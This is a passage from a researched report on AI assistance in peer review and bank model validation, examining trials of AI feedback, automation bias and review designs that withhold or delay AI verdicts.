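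The researchers randomly selected about half of the conference's 44,831 reviews for feedback. Of the 18,946 reviews that received it, reviewers revised 26.6%, compared with 9.4% in the control group. Reviews selected for feedback grew by an average of 21 words and control reviews by 7. Reviews that were revised after feedback grew by 80 words, but reviewers who revise are probably more diligent. Comparing all selected reviews with the control group is therefore a better measure of the tool's effect.

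Reviews seem to have improved where reviewers took the advice. Two AI researchers compared the original and revised versions of 100 reviews without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised version 89% of the time. However, Thakkar and colleagues had chosen reviews in which the reviewer had adopted more than 60% of the suggestions, so the 89% does not measure the average effect of offering feedback.

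The feedback barely affected judgments. During the review period, 8.1% of reviewers who received feedback changed at least one score, compared with 7.5% of controls, and the average change in scores did not differ significantly. The conference accepted 32.3% of papers with at least one review selected for feedback and 30.8% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Zou and Thakkar write in *Leveraging LLM feedback to enhance review quality* that this fits the tool's purpose, which was to improve the discussion, not to provide arguments for or against a paper.

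Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *What Happens When Reviewers Receive AI Feedback in Their Reviews?*, surveyed 51 of the reviewers and interviewed nine. One reported making "Some language changes, but not my decisions". They found no evidence that the tool made reviewers feel less ownership of their reviews, and more experienced reviewers were less likely to revise them. But 57% of respondents had revised a review, about twice the rate in the trial, so the survey over-represents people who acted on the advice.

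A bank could copy this arrangement. If a validator wrote that the scorecard's online sample was small, the tool might prompt the validator to state its size and name a test that would settle the concern. The validator could then add the figure and request a separate back-test. But a validator who had never noticed the online loans would get no help, because the tool comments only on what the validator has written.

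The same tool could also lead a validator to drop a sound finding by pointing to a passage in which the developer seems to answer it. One ICLR reviewer asked how a method performed on Llama, a family of language models. The tool pointed to results for Llama 2, and the reviewer asked about Llama 3 instead. That reviewer kept up the challenge, but the tool rarely made comments of this kind, so the trial provides little evidence of how often other reviewers would drop theirs.

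### What the three arrangements reveal about independence

The conferences left different parts of the work to the reviewer:

| Conference | What the AI supplied | When people received it | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICML 2026 | Help with reading and wording | While forming a judgment | Reviewers under a ban |
| AAAI-26 | A full critique without a score | Reviewers after their own review, senior members before recommending | None |
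| ICLR 2025 | Comments on the human's review | After the human had judged and scored | Reviews without comments |

ICLR provides the best evidence that people can use AI without giving up their own judgment, but its design made that easy because reviewers had already chosen a score, which the AI wasn't given. ICML suggests that help with reading need not shift judgments on average, although a third of respondents under its permissive policy used AI for more than that. AAAI's critique most resembles an AI-drafted validation report, but that pilot provides the weakest evidence on independence because it had no comparison group. None of the three officially showed anyone a recommendation to accept or reject, so they don't show how a bank's validator would respond to a recommendation to approve. Laboratory researchers have more directly tested the effect of withholding the recommendation.

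In an observational study, *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026) analysed more than 125,000 pairs of papers and reviews from ICLR, NeurIPS and ICML, as well as metareviews, in which area chairs sum up the reviews and recommend a decision. When reviewers' scores were equal, metareviews written with AI assistance leaned more towards acceptance than those written without it, while metareviews generated entirely by AI were harsher. This suggests that chairs who used AI assistance were not simply copying an AI's verdict, since that should have made their metareviews harsher too. But chairs chose whether to use AI, and those who were lenient or in a hurry may have used it more. The lean towards acceptance still matters for banks, because leniency is the more serious error when a faulty model is awaiting approval.

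*Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) also gives some reason to think that area chairs don't follow AI blindly. It compares human and AI reviews of 1,850 ICLR 2026 papers that had at least two reviews of each kind. In a random pair of one accepted and one rejected paper, the accepted paper had the higher average human score about 80% of the time and the higher average AI score 75% of the time. The final decisions therefore matched the human reviews somewhat more closely. Because chairs use the scores to make those decisions, the figures don't show which reviews were more accurate.

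NeurIPS is running a more direct test. For each paper, it randomly assigns participating reviewers to work without AI, with an AI they can question freely, or with one that offers more structured guidance. It logs every exchange, and area chairs rate the reviews without knowing which group each came from. The organisers don't appear to have published results yet. Researchers could use the logs to measure how often reviewers ask the AI for a verdict and whether their scores then match it, which they could not do with the ICML survey. They would also need papers with known faults to learn whether reviewers were wrong to follow the AI.

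## Evidence from banks: tools in use, surveys, tests and a failed validation

Banks publish much less about their validators than machine-learning conferences publish about their reviewers. Most of what is known comes from conference talks, surveys and articles by consultancies. Some banks use AI to help validators test models and draft reports, but no bank appears to have publicly documented a tool that recommends whether to approve a quantitative model such as a credit scorecard.

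### Drafts without verdicts

Santander UK's validation team spent 18 to 24 months building software that gathers the information needed for each type of model and writes a first draft of the validation report, setting out the data to examine and the tests to run. Dorothee Ancira, the bank's head of internal validation, described it in *Agentic AI set to drive end-to-end automation of MRM workflows*, a sponsored article on the trade site Risk.net. She argues that it gives validators room to think about the business and regulatory context and to challenge assumptions more effectively.

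Conventional automation produces the drafts before testing, so they contain no result or verdict for a validator to defer to. Ancira said the bank was only starting to think about adding AI. A draft could still lead to an omission error if it listed only the overall back-test and a busy validator looked no further. Ancira's argument is plausible, but it depends on validators using the saved time on the same model rather than the next one in the queue. Ancira gave no figures on findings before and after the change.

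The Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo has gone further, using generative AI to help convert code, run tests and draft reports, according to its head of validation, Gnutti (2025), in *AI Growth Forces Banks to Reinvent Model Validation and Governance*. The AI works from a closed set of documents, under human oversight. Gnutti does not list recommending a verdict among the uses, but a drafted report can contain findings and severity ratings that point towards one.

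Intesa had a pressing reason to automate because its models had increased from fewer than 300 in 2020 to nearly 700, and the share covered by independent validation had fallen below 70%. Without AI assistance, many of those models might not have been validated at all. A validator who defers too much to a tool still provides some protection, although the bank may overestimate how much.

Banks come closest to using machine verdicts when they test generative AI. A 2026 benchmarking study of 44 banks found that almost a third had partly automated this testing, according to Risk.net's *Banks are automating GenAI testing, but scope varies widely*. One method uses a language model to judge another model's output. Few of the banks use this method to facilitate autonomous sign-off, though "few" suggests that some do. Judging a chatbot's answers is a narrower task than deciding whether a scorecard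 suits online borrowers, so this is weak evidence that banks will soon automate verdicts on scorecards.

### Proposals and promised savings

Zanders, a risk consultancy, proposes a more ambitious AI tool that would work between the developer and the validator on simpler models that detect financial crime. It would read the developer's documents, draft answers to the validation questions, request missing evidence, and write proposed findings and a draft report. The validator would review and submit every report. Zanders would leave high-risk, complex models to human experts.

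Zanders also suggests that the tool could automatically close open points once the developer's answers are sufficient, which is a small form of approval. Suppose the validator asks how the invented scorecard performs on online loans, and the developer replies with the overall back-test. If the tool closes the question on the basis of that reply, the validator's final review will show nothing outstanding. Elsewhere in the same proposal, the tool only flags points that could be closed, which leaves the decision with the validator.

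Estimates of the time saved vary widely. Carlos Diaz of the consultancy McKinsey, who spoke alongside Ancira, said many banks report 20–30% faster validations from conventional automation. McKinsey's *Evolving model risk management in the age of AI* puts the possible saving at 30–50%, or more with AI. Zanders expects about 30% from a basic AI tool and believes an advanced one could save up to 80%. The research firm Celent (2025) credits a model-risk platform at General Bank of Canada with a 70% reduction in validation time, but that figure is relative to baseline estimates.

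None of these figures comes with a count of the faults that validators found or missed, so they are hard to interpret. Signing a draft unread saves more time than questioning it, so a large saving could mean that the software has removed tedious work, that validators have stopped challenging, or some of both.

Banks are under pressure to validate models faster. McKinsey's survey of banks in Europe, the Middle East and Africa found that annual validation volumes had risen by more than 10%, and about 80% of banks expected more models to need validation in the coming year.

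In July 2024, WatersTechnology's *Bot's job?* reported that some quants, the mathematicians who build and test banks' models, did not think AI could validate them, while supervisors cautiously welcomed the idea. AI has improved greatly since then, so these doubts carry less weight, but the improvement does not show whether validators will keep challenging it.

### What bankers think, and what they measure

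Wolters Kluwer, which sells compliance software to banks, surveyed 230 US banking professionals in April 2026 for its *AI Risk and Governance Index* (2026). When asked which "human-centric factor" posed the greatest risk to their AI safety framework, 34.21% chose automation bias, 27.19% misaligned incentives, 21.49% a skills gap and 17.11% staff using AI without authorisation.

This poll records opinions and does not measure how often anyone defers to AI. Respondents had to choose one of four options, so someone who chose automation bias might consider it only slightly worse than the others, or not very serious. Going by the percentages, 78 of the 228 respondents chose automation bias and 62 chose incentives, a gap small enough to be due to chance. The respondents worked in credit risk, compliance, regulatory reporting and other areas as well as model risk, and the question did not mention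 validation.

Wolters Kluwer concludes that training alone can't fix automation bias and that banks need to add friction and accountability to human review. The survey did not compare remedies, so it supports neither claim. Parasuraman and Manzey's review, described earlier, does support the claim about training.

The top two answers may also describe the same behaviour. Elaine Duffus of Wolters Kluwer told American Banker's *Another potential AI problem* that people rewarded for speed will probably defer to the AI and say its work looks good. In the same article, Ryan Hildebrand, chief innovation officer at Bankwell Bank in Connecticut, described output so good that the AI seems to understand things better than people do, and said, "I can see where verification doesn't happen like it should." This is a banker's first-hand impression, but it is only one person's view of AI at work generally.

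Banks nevertheless rely heavily on human review. In a survey of model-risk professionals by the industry association ProSight (2026), 71% said their institutions used human-in-the-loop review to control AI. Only 22% said they tested whether outputs were reasonable, and 10% said they measured how often the AI made things up. Generative AI was in use at 75% of institutions and agentic AI at 11%. For AI systems listed separately from models, 42% said their institutions never validated them. ProSight ran the survey before SR 26-2 excluded such tools from its scope.

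WatersTechnology's *Few banks formally evaluate GenAI human-in-the-loop controls* reports from the same benchmarking study that only one in five banks use tools to formally monitor whether human review works. Four of the six global systemically important banks that answered, along with two smaller challengers, track measures such as hit rates, escalations and error detection. At least a few large banks therefore probably have data on how often their staff catch an AI's errors, though not necessarily in model validation. Publishing that data would be more informative than another opinion survey.

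### An AI validation team, tested against nothing

Okpala, Golgoon and Kannan (2025) built a prototype AI validation team, which they describe in *Agentic AI Systems Applied to Tasks in Financial Services*. They worked at the credit card company Discover Financial Services but used only public data. Their first group of AI agents, the modelling crew, prepares data, selects and trains a model, and documents it. The second, the model-risk crew, checks the result. One agent compares the documentation with a modelling guide, another retrains the model to see whether the results match, a third assesses conceptual soundness, and a fourth tests the model on altered data. A fifth writes the report. A judge agent reviews the others' work and advises a human, who assigns all the tasks.

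Okpala and colleagues compared the modelling crew with other ways of building the same models. On card fraud, the crew's model caught 81.6% of frauds, against 70.4% for the best model from an automated model-building program, with similar precision. On loan defaults, the crew's model was 93.4% accurate, compared with 92.9% for the program's model and 93.7% for a popular solution on Kaggle, a data-science website.

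The model-risk crew had no such comparison. Nobody planted faults for it to find, and no separate team of validators examined the same models. The crew did produce useful results. For example, when it shifted the inputs to the loan-default model, accuracy fell to 79.1%, suggesting that the model might not work well on a different population. The researchers checked the crew's output themselves by rerunning the code and reading its inferences. Such checks can confirm that a calculation is right, but they can't show how many faults the crew missed.

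The work of Okpala and colleagues shows how careful people checking their own work can miss things that an outsider would question at once. The crew's model for credit card approval scored about 99.9% on the main measures of accuracy, and its most important inputs included ownership of a work phone, ownership of a mobile phone and family size. A sceptical validator would doubt this result and ask whether information about the outcome had leaked into the inputs. Okpala and colleagues instead took the model's stability on altered data as a sign that it had captured the patterns well. They also describe the 78% majority in the loan-default data as loans that had defaulted, which almost certainly reverses the labels.

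The prototype also lacks the independence that banks expect. One human directs both crews, and the model-risk crew's judge is a copy of the modelling crew's judge with a background in risk added. Both crews use the language models GPT-3.5 Turbo and DeepSeek-R1. Ancira warned against this arrangement, comparing it to having the same analyst do first-line and second-line work. Replacing these old models with newer ones would not be enough to make the second crew independent, because newer models also share errors.

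### Crediting AI only for what it adds

Ahmadi Achachlouei (2026), in *Separating Automation Gains from Agent Contributions in AI-Assisted Model Validation*, addresses the missing comparison. A bank that introduces an AI agent usually also digitises its evidence and automates its tests. If it then compares the new process with the old manual one, it credits the agent with the effects of all three changes. It can even credit the agent for reporting a fault that an ordinary test had already detected.

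The proposed remedy is to first build an automated process with version-controlled evidence, mandatory tests and human approval, but no language model. The bank compares this baseline with manual practice to measure what ordinary automation achieved, then adds one AI task and compares again. The agent is credited with a detection only if it finds a fault that the baseline has not reported. It may propose claims, requests and tests, but it may not set a severity, approve a model or close a point, which would rule out Zanders' automatic closure.

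To test the scoring, Ahmadi Achachlouei made six versions of an artificial credit scorecard, with five faults among them. In one version, a wrong weight raises a customer's score from 536 to 561, so the customer is accepted when they should be declined. The baseline reports three of the five faults.

The baseline misses the other two faults, which can be found only by questioning the developer's evidence. In the first case, the developer states that the scorecard's estimates of defaults are acceptable, but one group of customers had 45 defaults against 20 expected. If 20 were the right expectation, the count would seldom exceed 30 by chance, so the developer's statement is wrong. The overall back-test misleads about the invented bank's online loans in much the same way. In the second case, a study of a location variable lacks the evidence needed to tell how using the variable affects different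 groups.

Ahmadi Achachlouei then scored five scripted policies, which are fixed rules for responding to the files. No real AI agent took part.

| Scripted policy | Faults found (of 5) | Faults beyond the baseline (of 2) | Other errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal: gives the prepared correct answers | 5 | 2 | None |
| Parrot: repeats the baseline's report | 3 | 0 | None |
| Escalate-all: asks for more evidence on everything | 3 | 0 | 12 unnecessary actions |
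| Decoy flagger: reports harmless differences as defects | 3 | 0 | 9 false alarms on 14 harmless details |
| Anchored: adopts the developer's statements | 3 | 0 | Endorses all 3 false statements |

The anchored policy shows why a simple count of faults can mislead. It agrees with the statement that the default estimates are acceptable, despite the 45 defaults. It is still credited with three of the five faults and judges four of the six cases correctly, the same as the other flawed policies, because the baseline had already reported those three faults. A bank that looked only at the total would conclude that the tool finds 60% of faults. Under the stricter scoring, the tool finds no new faults and endorses every false claim the developer makes.

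The same problem can arise when a validator relies on the tool. If the validator of this scorecard signs an anchored draft, the file will contain three genuine findings and look like a critical review, although nobody has challenged the developer's most important claim.

After each round, the bank moves any AI finding that an ordinary test could have caught into the baseline, and records who discovered it. When Ahmadi Achachlouei added an automatic check of defaults by customer group, the baseline reported the 45 defaults. The anchored policy's count then rose from three faults to four, although the policy had not changed. For the invented bank, a routine split by sales channel would catch the online defaults without AI and without a validator having to think of it.

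The method also sets a minimum for the hours saved:

*h\** = (*C*/*N* + *c*) / *r*

Here *C* is the extra fixed cost of the tool, *N* the number of validations it will serve, *c* the extra non-labour cost of each validation, and *r* the cost of an hour of staff time. With a fixed cost of $100,000, a further $100 per validation and staff time at $150 an hour, the tool must save more than 67 hours per validation to cover its cost if the bank does 10 validations, or 14 hours if it does 50. These savings must be net of the time people spend checking and correcting the AI's work. Zanders reports that a financial-crime validation can take two people six to eight weeks, roughly 480 to 640 hours, so a net saving of 30% would be well above 67 hours. Covering the tool's cost may therefore be easier than showing that the agent finds anything new.

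The scripted policies test only the scoring, because the same project wrote the cases, the policies and the rules for marking them. The project's history is also a good argument for independent validation. Three earlier versions of the test passed all their own checks (15, 41 and 62 respectively) but contained nine defects. In one, the wording of the files hinted at the answers. In another, the program meant to compare two versions of the scorecard never ran one of them, so every comparison passed.

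Ahmadi Achachlouei plans a pilot in which two validators will score a real agent's unedited answers on 24 case files. This is the right way to judge an agent, but it won't show whether the agent's answers influence people. To test that, researchers could give some validators the anchored draft and others only the baseline report, then count how many in each group raised the 45 defaults.

### How well AI judges technical work

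Deferring to AI does less harm when its verdicts are good. AI is very strong where a computer can check the answer, such as in code or mathematical proofs. A validation verdict also depends on judgments that a computer can't check, such as whether 5,000 loans are enough or whether a weakness matters.

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) measured this kind of judgment in another field by asking AI models which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. Ten researchers had scored the proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test used 92 pairs of proposals for which one researcher was strongly confident and had scored them at least two points apart, so the choices should have been fairly clear.

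The best AI model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Most of the other AI models were close to chance. Baig and colleagues estimated that another researcher would agree 77% of the time. Because there were so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way, so the ranking of the models is unreliable. The 77% estimate comes from comparing scores sampled from researchers who had not discussed the proposals with the first researcher. A more usual comparison gives 83% but covers only 50 pairs.

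Swapping the order of the two proposals changed an AI model's stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. The models also gave too much weight to how directly a proposal answered the question it was written for, despite instructions not to. Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on the 74 pairs written for different questions, which implies that it did badly on the other 18. In validation, an AI reviewer with the same tendency might favour a developer's file that answers every heading in the bank's template, even if the answers are weak.

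The researchers agreed only 53% of the time before any discussion and before Baig and colleagues filtered the scores for confidence. If validators disagree as much about borderline models, a change of verdict after reading an AI's recommendation may reflect ordinary inconsistency rather than deference.

A reader commenting on *TASTE* on the online forum LessWrong objected that neither side had a fair chance, because the researchers had about ten minutes per proposal and the AI could not search the web. The objection is reasonable, and validators have far more time. They can also compare a scorecard's predictions with actual defaults, whereas research proposals have no results to check. Still, general ability does not seem to guarantee this kind of judgment, since Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance despite being among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents. Baig and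 colleagues think future models could close the gap with human researchers.

### JPMorgan's value-at-risk model

Human validators can approve a bad model without AI. In 2012, a London trading desk in JPMorgan Chase's Chief Investment Office lost more than $6 billion on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies repay their debts. The bank's management task force published its account in January 2013, and the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* in March. Both examined how the bank had approved a new model of the desk's portfolio's value at risk (VaR), an estimate of the most the portfolio should lose on all but its worst days.

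In January 2012, the portfolio had pushed the bank over its VaR limit. The traders' unit wanted a new model, which it expected to produce a lower figure. According to the task force, the developer had never built a VaR model and worked for the unit whose risk the model would measure. The bank's validators, its Model Review Group, approved the model at the end of the month. The Senate subcommittee found that the change halved the unit's VaR, from $132 million to $66 million, and ended the breach without the unit reducing its positions.

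The validators had seen some of the problems. The model ran on spreadsheets, and staff had to copy and paste data between them. The validators recorded this weakness and approved the model on the understanding that the unit would automate the process. The unit had not done so by the time the losses emerged. The validators also accepted limited back-testing. The task force found some evidence that they had sped up their review because of pressure from the unit, and thought this might have made them more willing to overlook operational flaws.

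They also missed an arithmetic error. To measure how far a rate had moved, the spreadsheet was supposed to divide the change by the average of the old and new rates, but it divided by their sum. A rise from 2% to 3% should have counted as 1 ÷ 2.5, or 40%, but came out as 1 ÷ 5, or 20%. The task force thought this had probably halved the measured volatility and lowered the VaR, though it could not tell how much lower the VaR was as a result. In May the bank went back to the old model and restated the unit's average VaR for the first quarter from $67 million to $129 million.

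This happened less than a year after US supervisors had made effective challenge the central principle of their guidance. JPMorgan's separate validation group had the technical knowledge to find the model's weaknesses, and it found several. But it lacked the influence, or perhaps the will, to delay the model until they were fixed.

Unaided validators are therefore an imperfect standard for judging AI-assisted ones. The earlier example used an invented figure of 70% for the share of faults they catch, and the true share could be lower under this kind of pressure. An AI tool that compared the spreadsheet's formulas with the model's description might well have caught the division error. But the validators already knew about the manual copying and approved the model anyway, and an AI's recommendation to approve with conditions would have made their approval easier to justify.

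## Designs that change what the validator sees, and when

If an AI recommendation makes a weak approval easier to justify, a bank can withhold the recommendation from the validator or show it only after the validator has formed a view. Researchers have tested both designs on other kinds of work, and the evidence is stronger for withholding the recommendation than for asking people to commit to an answer before seeing it.

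### Evidence without a verdict

The most detailed test of withholding comes from Google DeepMind. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked online workers to judge whether sentences written by Google's Gemini chatbot were factually accurate. They also built an AI fact-checker that splits a sentence into claims, searches the web, picks out quotations, explains what they imply for each claim and gives a verdict. They ran it 50 times on each sentence and measured its confidence by how much the runs agreed.

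Across all 1,918 sentences, the fact-checker was right 87.7% of the time and individual workers 75.1%. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or less, it was right only 60.5% of the time, and people working alone did better.

The researchers used those 280 sentences to compare ten conditions, with a separate group of about 70 workers in each. One group had no help. One saw the AI's search results, and another saw the search results and the quotations it had selected. Six groups saw some mixture that included its reasoning, verdict or confidence, and one saw the AI arguing both sides. Only the search results with quotations clearly raised accuracy, from 67.3% to 73.3%. Separating the sentences the AI got right from those it got wrong helps to explain why:

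| What workers saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdict | 86% | about 45% |

The last figure is estimated from that group's overall accuracy of 69.8%. The quotations helped when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong. Adding the reasoning and verdict helped more when the AI was right but led to heavy over-reliance when it was wrong. A verdict shown with only a confidence score also caused over-reliance. The loss with a verdict alone was too small to rule out chance.

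Jain and colleagues told every assisted worker that the AI could be misleading, but the warning didn't prevent overreliance. In a further experiment, they doubled the hourly pay of workers who reached 80% accuracy, but workers who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict still relied on them too much.

A bank could copy the successful condition by giving the validator page references and test results but no severity ratings or verdict. Whether this works better than showing the verdict depends on how often the tool is right. If the rates in the table held generally, showing the verdict would produce more correct answers than showing quotations alone once the AI was right more than about 74% of the time. The researchers found that some fuller displays beat quotations alone on sentences where the AI's confidence was higher. So a bank with an accurate tool might make fewer mistakes overall by showing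 the tool's verdicts, but it would miss more of the faults that only the validator would have caught.

A later wave of the experiment is the most relevant to specialists because the same pool of workers had more practice by then. Their unaided accuracy on the 280 sentences had risen to 74.1%, and the quotations no longer helped. Workers who saw everything, including the verdict and confidence score, were right 70.0% of the time, significantly less often than those with no help. Validators are practised too, so the best argument for giving them evidence alone may be that it does little harm, rather than that it helps them find faults.

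### Two suggested answers instead of one

A tool could also offer a choice of answers. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) showed people GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, on questions where the model was least confident. The questions came from nine sources covering long reading passages, advanced science, fact-finding and detecting deception. On 122 of the low-confidence questions, people's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's own 37.7%.

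Most of the gain came from adopting correct suggestions. Accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points on questions the AI got right and by 5.3 points, which could be due to chance, on questions it got wrong. Xu and colleagues call this over-reliance, but the result shows only that people seldom corrected the AI. It does not show that they gave up right answers of their own, since they did no worse than before on the questions the AI got wrong.

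Participants also tended to anchor on the first suggestion and discount the second, even when the second was correct. A validator who sees "approve" listed above "approve with conditions" might do the same. However, the participants were members of the public, many of whom had little chance of answering the science questions alone. A specialist should be better able to choose between two answers.

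The study also casts doubt on showing the tool's verdict only when the tool is confident. On the deception questions, GPT-5-mini's confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. A version of this approach did work in the earlier study by Jain and colleagues, which used the AI's answer where it was confident and the majority view of workers with quotations elsewhere. The combination was right 91.3% of the time, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone. A bank would have to check its own tool's confidence against known faults before relying on it in this way. Even then, if nobody challenged the models the tool was confident about, the bank would fall short of effective challenge on those models.

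### Pointing to what the validator lacks

An AI can also direct attention to facts the person is likely to have missed. In *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) had 421 people each guess the prices of 12 houses, then revise their guesses after seeing an AI's prediction. People had six facts about each house, but the researchers labelled two of them only "Feature X" and "Feature Y", so the AI could use them but people mostly could not.

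Some participants saw only the prediction. Others also saw a standard explanation, which showed how much each fact had raised or lowered the prediction. A third group saw the standard explanation with highlights on the facts that contributed most to the information the prediction added to people's own guesses. The average error fell by 6.94 percentage points with the highlights, 5.88 with the standard explanation and 5.96 with the prediction alone.

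The improvement is modest, and the researchers built the gap in people's knowledge into the task. People who saw the highlights reduced their error by just 5.31 points with a second AI that used only the four undisguised facts. The experiment measured average error, so it doesn't show whether highlights help people resist a wrong prediction.

For the invented scorecard, highlighting defaults among online borrowers would be useful if the bank's validators often forgot to check them. But the bank would first have to know what its validators forget. Guo and colleagues learned this by collecting guesses from people who had not seen the AI. A bank could learn it only by recording validators' conclusions before they see the tool's findings, which is the first step in judge-first review.

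### Making people answer first

In an early test of delaying AI suggestions, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (*To Trust or to Think*, 2021) showed 199 online workers photographs of meals and asked them to find the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and replace it. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some workers saw its suggestion at once. Others saw it only after committing to their own answer, waiting 30 seconds, or clicking a button.

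When the AI was wrong, workers who saw its suggestion at once chose the ingredient it suggested 64% of the time, compared with 48% for those who faced one of the three obstacles. The obstacles raised the share who chose the right ingredient from 8% to 27%. But workers with no AI were right on 49% of the same questions, so the obstacles reversed less than half of the drop in accuracy caused by the bad advice. Across all the questions, including those where the AI was right, accuracy was 57% with the obstacles and 56% without them.

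Buçinca and colleagues found no significant difference between the three obstacles, so their experiment doesn't show that committing to an answer works better than waiting. Workers found the versions with obstacles more complex. When the AI was wrong, they did best with the designs they liked and trusted least, which suggests that a bank shouldn't choose a workflow by asking validators which they prefer.

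Committing to an answer doesn't stop a person from being influenced later. The pathologists studied by Rosbach and colleagues made their own estimates first, but still moved about halfway towards the AI's on average. Recording a validator's first judgment is therefore useful partly because it lets the bank see whether the validator moved towards the AI's recommendation.

### When people read an AI summary

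*First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an AI summary influences people more when they read it before the evidence behind it or after. In the experiment, 278 people rated four products that they might buy for a friend. They read the seller's description, then either an AI summary of customer reviews or four actual reviews, and then the other, giving a rating after each step. The researchers also varied whether the summary and the reviews were positive or negative, and edited each product's summary to create both versions.

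In the study's model, reading a summary before the reviews moved ratings about 0.9 points in the summary's direction on a five-point scale, while reading it afterwards moved them about 0.4 points. The reviews had about the same influence whether people read them first or second. This supports showing the evidence before the AI's opinion.

The support is weaker for approvals. A negative summary moved ratings by about 1.5 points when it came first and 0.6 when it came second, but a positive one by only 0.3 and 0.2. Participants had already read the seller's description, which may have left their ratings little room to rise. A validator who has just read a developer's favourable account may be in a similar position. If so, the timing of an AI's "approve" would matter less than the timing of its "reject". However, participants could not avoid the reviews, which appeared on the next screen, whereas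 a validator often has to search for evidence against a model. An early "approve" could discourage that search.

People were also poor judges of what had influenced them. In about 28% of cases, the AI summary moved a person's rating more than the reviews did, yet the person ranked the reviews as more helpful. The reverse happened in about 5% of cases. This is another reason not to rely on validators' accounts of whether the tool changed their minds.

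Early advice may also make people less willing to admit that they don't know. In one experiment in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants withheld judgment 35% of the time without AI advice and 1% of the time with it. When they were paid for correct answers, the rate with advice rose only to 7%. Some of this drop could be reasonable, since advice can be informative, but it happened even when the advice was wrong. In validation, "I don't know" usually means asking the developer for another test. A validator who thinks 5,000 online loans may be too few should be able to say so before seeing the tool's recommendation.

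### A safety net in German breast screening

The largest trial of delayed advice took place in ordinary medical practice, in Germany's breast-screening programme. Two radiologists read each woman's scans independently. If either is suspicious, a group of radiologists discusses the case and decides whether to recall her for more tests. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, studied an AI system at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Their study, PRAIM, covered 461,818 women, and at least one radiologist used the AI for 260,739 of them.

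The system included a "safety net" for scans that the AI considered highly suspicious. The radiologist read the scan without seeing this warning. If the radiologist judged it normal, an alert appeared, marked the suspicious area and asked for a second look. The counts for the AI group were:

| Step | Examinations |
|---|---|
| AI found the scan highly suspicious | 3,959 |
| Radiologist read it as normal and saw an alert | 2,233 |
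| Radiologist accepted the alert | 1,077 |
| Woman recalled | 541 |
| Cancer diagnosed | 204 |

Radiologists changed their minds after 48% of the alerts, and the accepted alerts contributed to finding 204 cancers, 12% of those found in the AI group. Eisemann and colleagues write that these cancers would otherwise have been missed. That may be slightly too strong, because the second radiologist could have flagged some of them. Radiologists rejected the other 1,156 alerts, and the study did not follow the women long enough to show how often those rejections were correct.

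After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the AI and 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). They also recalled slightly fewer women when using it. But the study was not randomised. Radiologists chose for each scan whether to use the AI, and some chose after seeing how it had classified the scan. The researchers adjusted for this and got similar results with several other methods, but adjustment can't replace random assignment. Much of the increase also came from very early cancers, some of which might never have caused harm. At least one author worked for Vara, which makes the system.

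The same system also labelled 59% of the scans in the AI group "normal", and radiologists could see this label before reading the scans. They spent a median of 16 seconds on these scans and 30 seconds on those with no label. They found 20 cancers among 154,891 scans labelled normal, or 0.13 per 1,000. In the comparison group, radiologists reading without the AI found 25 cancers among 107,164 scans that it would have labelled normal, or 0.23 per 1,000.

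That difference is consistent with the label making radiologists less careful, but it does not prove that the label did harm. The numbers are small, and the two groups sent almost the same share of these scans for discussion (5.2% and 5.1%), which suggests that radiologists using the AI did not simply clear them without scrutiny. The difference does justify a randomised test of the label.

In the earlier formula for a hundred models, *d* is the share of their own objections that validators drop after the AI approves. A safety net makes *d* zero, because a validator who objects never sees the AI's approval. If validators still dismissed half of the AI's objections (*u* = 0.5), the validator and the AI together would catch 82% of faults. That would fall to 75% if validators also saw the AI's approvals and dropped half of their own objections when the AI approved. With the safety net, the validator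 would see about 10 alerts per 100 models, and a quarter of them would be correct. In the German study, 9% of alerts led to a cancer diagnosis.

### What a judge-first validation would look like

A bank could combine both ideas by withholding the AI's overall verdict and delaying its findings. Nobody appears to have tested the full sequence, with validators or anyone else, but it might run as follows:

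| Stage | What the validator sees | What the validator records |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | The developer's file, the tool's table of facts with page references, and test results | Any further tests the model needs |
| Preliminary judgment | Nothing new | A verdict, findings with severities, and open doubts, which the system then locks |
| AI findings | The tool's findings, without severities or a verdict | Which findings are new |
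| Reconciliation | Both sets of findings side by side | A reason for every finding added, changed or dropped |

Suppose the validator of the invented scorecard splits the back-test, finds the excess defaults among online borrowers, rates the weakness as high and locks the judgment. The validator then sees the tool's findings, which mention only the small online sample. To lower the rating, the validator now has to explain in writing why the online defaults matter less. Without the locked record, the validator might have settled for a milder rating without anyone knowing.

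If the validator doesn't think of the split, their preliminary judgment is to approve. The tool then flags the online defaults, and the validator adds the finding and records that it came from the tool. The bank catches the fault and learns something about what its validators overlook.

The tool's findings can still suggest a verdict, as AAAI's reviews without scores could. A stricter version would copy the German safety net and show only serious problems that the validator had not raised. The validator would then not see which of their objections conflicted with the tool's output, so the tool would not lead them to drop any. Mistaken objections would also stand, which would delay more models that are sound.

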